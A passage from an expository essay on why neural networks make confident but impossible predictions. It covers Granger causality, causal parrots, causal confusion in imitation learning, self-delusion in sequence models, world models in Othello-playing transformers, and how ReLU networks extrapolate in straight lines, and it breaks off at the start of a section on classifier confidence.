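A network that has learned only succession can usually pass for one that has learned causes, for two reasons. First, causes come before their effects, so the past events that are useful for prediction often include the causes. Second, networks are mostly used in situations that resemble their training data. People read barometers far more often than they push the needles, so 66% is usually the figure they need. Testing the network on new days from the same weather station will therefore reveal no fault.

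Economists and biologists have long used a formal version of this search. As Yuan and Shou, in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, explain, one variable "Granger-causes" another if its history improves predictions of the other beyond what the rest of the record allows. The name comes from the economist Clive Granger. In symbols, $X$ Granger-causes $Y$ if, at some time $t$,

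$$P(Y_t \mid X_{<t}, Y_{<t}, Z_{<t}) \neq P(Y_t \mid Y_{<t}, Z_{<t})$$

where $<t$ stands for all earlier times and $Z$ for every other variable on record. Training a network to predict the next item in a sequence has a similar effect, because the network comes to use an earlier item when that item improves its predictions.

*Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) stresses that this is a statement about prediction and not about interventions. It identifies a cause only under further conditions:

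- The record must include every common cause. Yuan and Shou describe a hidden variable that affects one observed variable after one time step and another after two. The variable that changes earlier then predicts the later one and looks like its cause. Pressure, needle and storm have exactly this structure.
- Causes must act with a delay that the record can capture. The theorem that justifies Granger's method, as given by Wünsche (2024), in *Time Series*, starts from a system without instantaneous effects. Weekly measurements of a process that changes daily can hide a real cause.
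- Measurements must be reasonably accurate, since noise can both hide real causes and suggest false ones.
- The system needs some randomness. If two variables simply copy each other's previous value, each one's own value from two steps ago already determines its present value. The other's history adds nothing, so the test misses both causes.

When these conditions hold, the method works because only an earlier variable that directly affects the outcome can improve a prediction that already uses everything else. If the record includes pressure, the needle no longer improves the prediction, so the method excludes it. The theorem of Nichani and colleagues on how transformers learn causal structure applies to this favorable case, because each token's parent is in the sequence. Ordinary text and video don't always include the causes of the events they describe or show.

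### Causal parrots

Language models seem to contradict the hierarchy theorem, since they learn from text without changing anything in the world and can still answer many questions about interventions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to causal facts already stated in the text. A person could discover that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and adding some causal assumptions, but an encyclopedia already states the conclusion. A network can answer a question about cause by reproducing that statement, even if it has learned only which words go together.

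Their formal version uses two structural causal models, one that describes the world and another, which they call a "meta" model, that generates data about the first. Observing the meta model's data is enough to answer questions about interventions in the world. Their example starts from a real correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. National wealth is a plausible cause of both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are wealthy. Chocolate consumption is high if a country is wealthy and a coin lands heads, and the number of laureates is high if the country is wealthy and a separate coin lands heads.

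In this version a quarter of all countries have many laureates, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do. Forcing every country to eat more chocolate would leave the share at a quarter. Nobody could work this out from the figures for chocolate and laureates alone, but they could from a diagram with arrows from wealth to both and no arrow from chocolate to laureates. Text contains many sentences that give the same kind of causal information as such a diagram.

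Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model gives a correct causal answer only when its training text contained the fact and repeating it reduced the training loss. They call such models "causal parrots". The conjecture also explains confident errors, because text contains both true and false causal claims and training on prediction rewards a model for reproducing either.

They acknowledge that the conjecture is very hard to prove, since someone would have to trace the facts in the training text and show that repeating them was the best way to lower the loss. One of their results also fits the conjecture poorly. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, correctly answered all six questions about chains of causes between invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". No training text could have contained those facts, so GPT-4 must have applied a general pattern to the facts in the question.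 A model that can do this has learned more than a list of causal statements, although it may still have learned the pattern from text.

### Copying the brake light

The difference between predicting and causing matters most when a network acts, because its actions change its later inputs. In imitation learning, a network trains on recordings of an expert and learns to predict the expert's next action from what the expert could see. It then carries out the actions it predicts.

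de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, a driver who has just braked is usually still braking, so the light is an excellent predictor of braking. A network can achieve a low training loss by braking whenever the light is on. On the road this fails. The light comes on only after the car has braked, so a network that waits for it will not start braking for a pedestrian. The same network trained with the dashboard covered has to use the pedestrian, and drives well.

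De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In Pong, for example, they showed this action as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's moves almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. But those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra number predicted held-back moves better than the one without it, but scored lower when playing the game.

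The same pattern appeared in an earlier driving experiment, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, but drove worse. It covered only a little more than half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions, an average of 6.5 against 3.4.

This case differs from the barometer because the true cause, the pedestrian, is in the input. A network that used it would also fit the recordings, so the training data allow the right answer. More demonstrations can sometimes help, because they contain more moments when a driver starts braking while the light is off. In other cases they can't. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot-learning problem in which part of the network can reproduce a term of its target exactly by copying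 its input. Copying therefore remains a perfect solution to the imitation problem however much data the researchers add.

Interventions can expose the mistake. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, with each subset representing a hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions. They then compared these hypotheses, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where they implied different actions or by running the network with different subsets and measuring the rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead changed a task's starting state to find inputs that do not influence the expert. Their method does not require asking the expert further questions.

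These failures are still common. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the "copycat problem," in which an imitator learns to repeat its previous action. A driving network that receives the car's speed may likewise learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and then never start moving. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, each type of failure has so far needed its own remedy, unless developers can keep consulting an expert during training. Some researchers blame the change in inputs when the imitator takes over, and reject confusion about causes as an explanation. The two explanations are compatible, because the change in inputs makes reliance on the brake light harmful.

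### When a model's own output counts as evidence

Even a model that has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly can also go wrong when it generates a sequence, because each output becomes part of its next input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can lead the model to treat its own guess as certain.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to contain the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A sequence model trained on them learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that an opened box always contains a prize. Both are correct as predictions about the expert.

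Now the model chooses a box itself, sampling from its learned probabilities, and the choice becomes part of its input. It then predicts a prize with probability 1 whichever box it picked, although the true chance is one half.

Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that is open. Because the expert always opens the right box, $P(a \mid \theta)$ is 1 when $a = \theta$ and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies each box's earlier chance of one half by this factor, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If box 1 is open, the chance that it holds the prize is

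$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0} = 1$$

The expert's choice is therefore evidence of where the prize is. The formula wrongly treats a random choice by the model as the same kind of evidence, as if the expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

Their remedy is to count the model's own action as an intervention. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ then disappears, since the model chose without knowing $\theta$:

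$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Observations after the action still count as ordinary evidence. If a frog turns up, the model can infer that the prize is in the other box.

The correction requires knowing the causal order. If opening a box made the prize appear there, the model's certain prediction would be correct. Recordings of choices and contents alone are consistent with both possibilities: the prize was already in the box, or opening the box made it appear.

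A longer example shows why later evidence may fail to correct the error. Ortega and colleagues used a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Before playing, an imitator gives every machine a 20% chance of being the best.

Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss makes machine 3 a third as likely as any other machine to be the best, which lowers its chance to about 8%. But if the imitator also treats its own choice as the expert's, that choice alone makes machine 3 six times as likely as any other. Together, the two effects make it twice as likely, so its chance rises to 33% and the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 despite losing.

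In three sample runs of 20 rounds, imitators that counted their own actions as evidence tended to repeat earlier choices, and two of the three favored a wrong machine. Those that treated their actions as interventions tried more machines and came to prefer the best one.

Language models generate text in the same kind of loop. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then names cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. In the training data, people who wrote about a menu had often read it, so their words were evidence of what it contained. The assistant had not read this menu. If its sentence still counts as evidence, an answer that began as one possibility among several can make matching statements later in the text much more probable, which would produce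 high confidence without any new information.

To prevent this, Ortega and colleagues propose a change to training that they call "counterfactual teaching". The model predicts the expert's next action and then takes its own action, which becomes part of its input. The expert then reveals what they would have done in that situation, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. The model still learns to predict the world's responses from what really happens. Since its own actions during training come from a learner without the expert's knowledge, it stops treating them as evidence of that knowledge.

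Recordings alone are not enough for this method. If the model opens box 2 but the expert in the recording opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording in which the expert opened box 2 can't be used instead, because the prize may have been in a different place. Even recordings of every possible sequence would not solve the problem, because the expert's hidden knowledge influenced all of them.

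The harm this does depends on the rest of the input. If the input shows where the prize is, the model's own choice adds no information and both calculations agree. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical cases where the input reveals enough about the situation. For example, a chatbot with the menu in its prompt is much safer in this respect than one without it.

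### When the data contain interventions

The hierarchy theorem applies most strongly to a network trained only on passive observation, but few large training sets are purely observational. Videos show people pushing and dropping things, and text includes the results of experiments. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives rewards for the results, and Bareinboim and colleagues place that method at the level of intervention.

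Data of this kind can correct the error in the barometer example. Suppose someone forces the needle down on a random tenth of days and records each time they do it. Storms follow on 31% of those days. A network that learns to predict the weather from the needle and this record is still doing ordinary prediction, but it now gives the right answer for a forced needle as well, so it has learned the effect of an intervention from a sequence.

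Without the note, forced and natural falls look the same, and storms follow 57% of all falls, a figure that is wrong for both kinds of day. Choosing the days at random also matters. If someone pushed the needle down only when the sky looked dark, the note would itself become a sign of a storm. Recordings of human action often have this defect, because people act for reasons that the recording omits. The doctors in the drug example intervened on every patient they treated, yet their records made a harmful drug look helpful.

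Causal statements in text avoid some of these difficulties, since a report of a randomized trial can give the effect directly. But they are only as reliable as the people who wrote them, and they cover only what someone has investigated and written down. To predict the effect of an intervention that is missing from its training data, a network has to generalize from the interventions in that data, which will work if it has learned the mechanism behind them.

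Hidden causes also do not explain every impossible prediction. In the video model of Kang and colleagues, the ball reversed direction even though the input frames determined its state. More videos of the same kind, with slower balls, could have supplied the missing case, whereas no number of extra days of data would have corrected the error in the barometer example.

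## The view that predicting well means recovering the mechanism

To predict a rolling ball's motion well, a network has to work out the ball's velocity, which no single frame shows. According to the second explanation of confident errors, which generalizes from such cases, a network can predict very well only if it represents the process that generates its data. On this view, an impossible output is a sign that something specific was missing from the input, the training data or the network's design.

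### What a good predictor must keep

Suppose a source prints a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 with equal probability, and repeats these three steps forever. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this source to explain why predicting only the next item can require information about a more distant future.

Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know which step comes next. If the first two digits are 0 1, the next one must be the random digit. If they are 1 0, it is equally likely that the 0 was random and another 0 follows, or that the 0 began a new round and a 1 follows. The chance of a 1 is therefore one half in both cases, and a predictor that treated them alike would predict the next digit just as well as one that distinguished them.

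A predictor that merged the histories 0 1 and 1 0 would predict less accurately two digits ahead. Suppose the next digit is 0 in both cases. After 0 1 0 a new round begins, so the following digit is certainly 0. After 1 0 0 the last digit must have begun a round, so the following digit is certainly 1. A predictor can safely merge two histories only if they give the same probabilities for everything that might follow.

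One way to keep all the necessary differences is to track a belief state, a list of probabilities for the source's possible hidden states given everything observed so far. Here the hidden state is the step that comes next. After 0 1, the belief state gives the random step a probability of 1. After 1 0, it gives one half to each of the two fixed steps. When a new item $x$ arrives, the old belief state $\eta$ becomes

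$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the probabilities that the source prints $x$ and moves from one hidden state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An optimal predictor must therefore know how the source works and also keep track of where the source is in its cycle.

The mathematical result behind this argument applies most directly to networks that carry a single summary forward from step to step. A transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens again at every position, so it might not need to keep the same summary, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

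### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source with three hidden states and three symbols. The possible belief states for this source form a fractal inside a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The researchers then fitted a linear formula to turn the 64 numbers at each position in the last layer into the correct belief state. The formula reproduced the fractal. It also worked on inputs they had not used to fit it, and it failed when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input.

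A second source printed two random bits and then a third that depended on whether the first two matched. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The transformer represented those states differently, even though it didn't need to distinguish them to predict the next bit. Distances between its internal representations closely followed distances between belief states, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Differences in next-bit probabilities explained the distances between representations much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.31. The complete belief state appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

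These sources had at most five hidden states. The experiments showed that the information was present but did not test how the network computed it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) attributes the updating to a particular algorithm that attention carries out.

The hidden states behind ordinary text are unknown, so a model's internal numbers can't be checked against them. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) addresses this by adding a known hidden state. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its internal numbers in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbors. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text alone. A linear formula applied to the new model's internal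 numbers identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer given the whole setup.

The fit to the ideal observer's belief states was moderate, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognizing the current direction by its effect on the words, and only about 0.08 came from learning which direction tends to follow which. The two models did equally well before the first change of direction in a document, when knowing the order could not help.

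### Reading a board from a network's activations

The board game Othello offers a clearer test, because its hidden state is easy to check. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of the player's own color, and every move must flip at least one. A record of the game lists only the squares the players chose, so working out the colors on the board requires applying the rules.

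Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million such records, generated from random legal moves. They gave it neither the rules nor any information about the board. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

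They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict each square's contents from the transformer's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on a transformer with random weights, so most of the information came from the transformer's training and not from the probe.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then checked whether the predictions matched the legal moves on the original board or the altered one. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network was applying the rules for legal moves to positions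 outside its training data.

Later work simplified the finding and limited it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network stores each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, a simple linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, whereas linear probes for black and white had never done better than about 75%. But from the middle of the game onward, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board became readable in. It probably has shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Altering the stored board still changed its predictions late in the game, so the network uses the board alongside any shortcuts.

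*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained single transformers on pairs of games with different rules, so that the same moves could lead to different boards. The transformers used largely the same internal format for both games and differed mainly where the rules conflicted. A signal in the middle layers determined which rules the network applied, and the researchers could switch it by hand. When two games differed sharply, the network settled on one of them early. It could therefore be confidently wrong if it settled on the wrong game.

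Othello is a favorable case for this view because the moves completely determine the board, and in the random games no player chose a move for reasons missing from the record.

### When adapting requires a causal model

While probes show what particular networks have learned, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about what any agent must have learned if it performs well enough. An agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and its regret is the gap between its average score and the best possible one. If regret stays low under a large enough set of interventions on the environment, the agent's decisions contain an approximate causal model of everything that influences its score. The model becomes exact as regret approaches zero.

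The proof works by finding the points where the agent changes its decision. In the barometer example, suppose a forecaster without instruments earns a point for correctly announcing "storm" or "no storm". An experimenter tells the forecaster that a machine will create a storm with probability $r$, and that otherwise someone will force the needle down. The best policy is to announce a storm once its total probability exceeds one half:

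$$r + (1 - r) \times 0.31 = 0.5, \qquad r \approx 0.275$$

An observer who sees only the announcements can find this switching point and work backward to the 31%. If the experimenter forces the needle up instead, the switch comes at the same point, so the needle doesn't affect storms. In the imaginary world where the needle controls the weather, a perfect forecaster would announce a storm after a forced fall even at $r = 0$. No forecaster can give the best answers in both worlds without knowing which one it is in.

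The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must do well under all "local" interventions, which set or shift a variable without regard to the others, and under random mixtures of them. These include interventions on variables that the agent can't observe.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place, but gets no further training.
- Its decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that determine its score, as when a forecast leaves the weather unchanged. The best decision must also depend on the environment.
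- A few finely balanced environments are exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how widely the outcomes spread but not their average.

A low loss is not enough for a passive predictor to meet the first condition. The loss measures performance on one stream of data, while the theorem assumes success after that stream has changed. Observations alone usually don't show what causes what, so a learner that has only observations isn't guaranteed to adapt to every intervention. The theorem therefore supports the view that robust success requires causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that ordinary prediction provides it.

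### Agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) varied the agent's goal instead of its environment. For example, a robot might have 100 attempts at the same shot. It can meet its goal by succeeding either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, but its first action commits it to one of these options. If each shot succeeds with probability 0.7, the better option switches when $k$ is near 70. Someone who varies $k$ and watches the robot's choices can therefore estimate the probability.

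Applied to every action in every state, this method recovers the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps and its chance of success is never more than a fraction $\delta$ below the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.105 with 51 steps and 0.033 with 501. Success on longer goals requires a more accurate model. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

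This theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state and can reach any state from any other, and that the rules never change. It also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent with only immediate goals may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Even for agents with longer goals, the recovered model doesn't show which of two variables causes the other when both change within the same time step.

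This theorem doesn't cover passive predictors either, because they have no goals and take no actions. Nothing guarantees that their estimates of what comes next are right for an action missing from their data.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakened several of the conditions. Low average regret is enough, and the agent may choose its actions partly at random. If the agent sees only part of the state, success at suitable prediction tasks requires a memory that works much like a belief state. Nayebi also found that even a perfect model of each action's effects is generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions about what a different action would have done on the same occasion. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is not competent on all the goals in question, a different model of the world can explain its behavior just as well, so watching the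 behavior is not enough to recover the true model.

### Learning from recorded experiments

A passive learner can still learn about interventions if its data include interventions made by others. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a learner can also learn how to discover causal relationships that are absent from its data.

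The simplest environment had five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effects. It then received a goal, such as maximizing E, and used what it had found to choose the best intervention. A transformer-based agent learned only by predicting the expert's actions.

In the training episodes, D never affected E, directly or through other variables. In the test episodes, D was a major influence on E, and in the hardest version it was the best variable to change. The agent now carried out its own interventions. It scored close to the best possible, and its choices matched the expert's strategy much more often than they matched simpler rules based on correlations or on the largest change seen so far. In a version with ten variables, it learned to test only the five that a cue marked as relevant, including sets of five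 it had never seen in training.

This result differs from the example of the prize and the frog because the experts had different kinds of information. In that example, the expert had private information about the prize, so copying it led a model to treat its own guess as knowledge. The expert in these experiments learned the causal links during the episode, through actions whose results the imitator could also see. The imitator obtained the same information by repeating the same tests. In a follow-up experiment, observing without performing the tests was not enough for it to succeed.

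Lampinen and colleagues found a similar ability in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a text game, the model had to find out by experiment whether color, shape or texture determined the reward. Its four worked examples covered only two of these features, yet it could solve new cases that depended on the third, though only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. This counts against the "causal parrots" conjecture in its strongest form, because the model found an answer that its examples did not contain.

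The environments were small and the experts were systematic. Few ordinary records of human action are so complete, although accounts of how someone fixed a program often give each action, the reason for it and its result.

### What an impossible output points to

On this view, someone who finds an impossible output should ask what kept the network from recovering the mechanism.

A model may make an impossible prediction because it lacks information about the state of the scene. Suppose a ball rolls behind a pillar, and by the time it should come out, the frames that showed it are no longer in the model's input. A video with no ball is then a reasonable continuation of the input, but impossible given the whole scene. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* that most video models keep no separate record of the state and depend on the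 stored frames. Longer memory should fix such errors.

Thin data can have a similar effect even when the input is complete. Li and colleagues also trained an Othello network of the same design on about 112,000 championship games instead of 20 million random ones. The network's top predictions were illegal 5.17% of the time, about 500 times the rate for the larger set. Its internal board was also less accurate, and the best probe misclassified about 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the larger set. The comparison links illegal moves to a poorly learned board state, but it doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, because championship games differ from random ones in other ways too.

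The design of the network can also be at fault. Many video models let each frame draw on later frames as well as earlier ones, which, according to Wang and colleagues, stops the models from inferring causes in order. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example, in which transformers were trained on five hidden processes combined into one stream of symbols. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. The transformers used about 10 when the processes were independent. When the processes were linked, the transformers still tracked them separately at first, which made their predictions worse, and corrected this only gradually. A video model with the same tendency might predict a plausible path for each of two balls but let the balls pass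 through each other.

The model predicted that the ball would reverse direction even though it had the ball's full state. The error therefore came from either the lack of slow balls in the training data or a design that handled their absence badly.

### Different mechanisms with the same predictions

The main objection is that good prediction may not single out one mechanism. The two barometer worlds, for example, have identical records. Shai and colleagues accept a version of this point in their 2024 paper, noting that infinitely many hidden sources can generate the same stream of symbols. They show only that a predictor must separate histories with different futures. It must therefore recover the simplest description that predicts the stream, which may not be the mechanism that produced it.

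Recent work on world models has made the objection more precise. A theorem in *Dual-Frontier* (2026) describes a model that is exactly right about everything an agent encounters, where the only remaining uncertainty is about actions the agent has not tried. Repeating the same behavior never resolves that uncertainty, but trying those actions can. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) finds a similar problem in a method that predicts internal representations instead of pixels. If the network's predictor is flexible enough, it can compensate for a distorted representation of the state without changing the loss.

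Other results show when recovery does succeed. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the best possible predictor must represent the true state, apart from a rotation or reflection of its coordinates. A nearly optimal predictor comes close to representing the state this way, but the guarantee weakens when distorted versions of the state predict almost as well as the true one. *AnyGoal* (2026) considers worlds that switch between regimes such as free motion and collision. Several ways of dividing events into regimes and rules can explain the same training data, so its analysis must assume that the network can tell which regime applies. The analysis also assumes the right rules, but only for the kinds of situation the training data cover.

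These results support a narrower version of the view, that prediction forces a network to recover the distinctions its training data test. The random Othello games tested nearly all of these distinctions, and the network learned the board. The videos of balls tested far fewer. Both the true-speed rule and the rule with a minimum speed of 2.5 require the network to work out velocity, so training it to predict well doesn't favor either one.

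## The view that errors follow from the shape of the learned function

The true-speed rule and the rule with a minimum speed of 2.5 both fit the training videos of balls. According to the third explanation of confident errors, which such rule a network learns depends on its design and on how training adjusts its weights. On this view, the learned rule may give physically impossible predictions whether the network has learned causes or only which events follow others.

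A trained network is a formula with fixed numbers in it, and it returns an output for any input of the right size. An ordinary network has no step that checks whether an input resembles the training data, and it can't return a blank answer unless its designers add that option. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that the network performs the same operation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so its answers are just as fluent.

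*Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) describes extrapolation as ill-posed in general, because infinitely many functions can agree within the training range and differ outside it. A better fit to the data therefore does not solve the problem. Suppose a network learns how far an object falls in $t$ seconds from examples up to 2 s. In free fall, the distance is $4.9t^2$ meters. If the object were a crane's load that fell freely for 2 s before a brake held its speed constant, the data up to 2 s would be identical. Only the network's inductive bias can favor one function over the other.

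### Why the prediction becomes a straight line

The rule that replaces negative sums with zero has the name ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. A unit that computes $\max(0, t-1)$ gives zero until 1 s and then rises in a straight line, so its graph has one bend. Two such units can already imitate the falling object:

$$f(t) = 4.9\max(0, t) + 9.8\max(0, t-1)$$

This gives the correct distances of 0, 4.9 and 19.6 m at 0, 1 and 2 s. Between those times it follows straight lines where the true graph curves, so at 0.5 s it gives 2.45 m instead of about 1.23 m.

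Larger ReLU networks have the same basic shape:

1. Each unit in the first layer contributes at most one bend.
2. A sum of such units is straight between the bends.
3. The next layer adds these sums and replaces negative results with zero. This can create new bends, but it can't turn a straight piece into a curve.
4. A finite network therefore has a finite number of straight pieces, and beyond the last bend its output continues in one straight line forever.

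With several inputs, the pieces become regions with flat sides. Inside each region, the output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A straight path can't re-enter a region after leaving it, so one that leads away from the data eventually stays in a single region.

Training data determine where the bends go. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve hidden units to compute $x^2$ between −3 and 3. When they increased the number of examples from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from placing the bends better. Outside the training range, there are no examples to determine where a bend should go, so the last piece continues.

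For the two-unit network, the last piece has a slope of 14.7 m/s and reaches 49 m at 4 s. With more bends near 2 s, the final slope approaches the object's true speed at that moment, 19.6 m/s. At 4 s the network then gives

$$19.6 + 19.6 \times (4 - 2) = 58.8 \text{ m}$$

instead of $4.9 \times 4^2 = 78.4$ m. The predicted object stops accelerating at 2 s, as if gravity had vanished. The error grows as $4.9(t-2)^2$, so by 10 s the network gives 176.4 m and the true distance is 490 m. Extra units or extra examples from the first two seconds would not help, because 58.8 m is the result of an almost perfect fit.

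A finite number of linear pieces guarantees only that the output eventually becomes straight, possibly very far from the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that the output straightens quickly. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks in an idealized setting, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, and its difference from that constant shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to distance. They also fitted straight lines to the predictions of ordinary networks of various depths and widths just outside the training range, and $R^2$ was always above 0.99. These networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

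### When a straight continuation is correct

If the true rule is straight, continuing in a straight line gives the right answer. Rocha and colleagues give the example of $|x|$, two straight lines that meet at zero. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero continues both lines with almost no error. They conclude that a network extrapolates successfully only if it can represent the rule exactly and the data show which exact rule applies. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it will not produce the other forty-seven.

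The rule for predicting a freely rolling ball's next position, twice the latest position minus the one before, is also linear. Xu and colleagues proved, in their idealized setting, that a ReLU network learns a linear rule everywhere if it has enough examples and they extend in every direction from the origin. Records in which every ball moves right at 2.5 to 4 units per second don't meet this condition, since they contain no pair of positions for a ball at rest. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will handle slower balls, even if it receives exact positions. A video model has a harder task, because the next frame's pixels are not a linear function of earlier pixels.

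Gaps in the data also connect this explanation with the one about learned succession. Xu and colleagues mention a collection of images in which camels appear only in deserts. The collection has no combinations such as a camel on grass, so the examples don't determine the function's values there. A network that relies on sand to recognize camels has both learned a misleading static correlation and extrapolated badly to a region without examples.

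### Activation functions other than ReLU

ReLU is one of several activation functions, the simple rules that a network applies to each sum. Two older ones, sigmoid and tanh, level off for large sums, whether positive or negative. Dakhmouche and Gorji proved that a network built from either, with one input and one output, approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training range. Such a network would predict that the falling object slows down and stops in midair. When Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, its output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although $x^2$ already reaches 36 at $x = 6$.

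Many transformers use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. A single GELU unit rises almost in a straight line on one side and approaches zero on the other. A network needs units facing both ways to fit $x^2$, so it can go far wrong on both sides of its training range. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 such networks, and the output of 14 continued in a nearly straight line on both sides. At $x = 200$, one of these gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

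Changing the activation function can help if it suits the problem. Xu and colleagues found that networks with a quadratic activation could extrapolate a quadratic function, such as the distance an object falls over time, but only if they had two layers, because more layers produce higher powers. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions if the training range was wide enough, but failed on other functions.

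Dakhmouche and Gorji tried a more general change, combining small networks of different depths so that the parts would vary in different ways. This reduced the extrapolation error on a sine wave from 1.172 to 0.082, but raised it on a tanh function from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data, the error fell by about 23% over the shortest forecast window and by about 1% over the longest. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports a similar gain for simulated objects in flight and in collisions. The researchers gave the network a better-matched set of basic functions, and it predicted motion outside the training range more accurately. This improvement did not come from a closer fit within that range.

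Rocha and colleagues argue that all known repairs of this kind require people to supply the right structure in advance. If so, fitting the training data more closely would not be enough to make a larger network of the same design extrapolate correctly.

### Confidence that grows with distance

So far the networks have predicted quantities. A classifier instead gives each class a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the leading one depends only on the margin $m$ between the scores:

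$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

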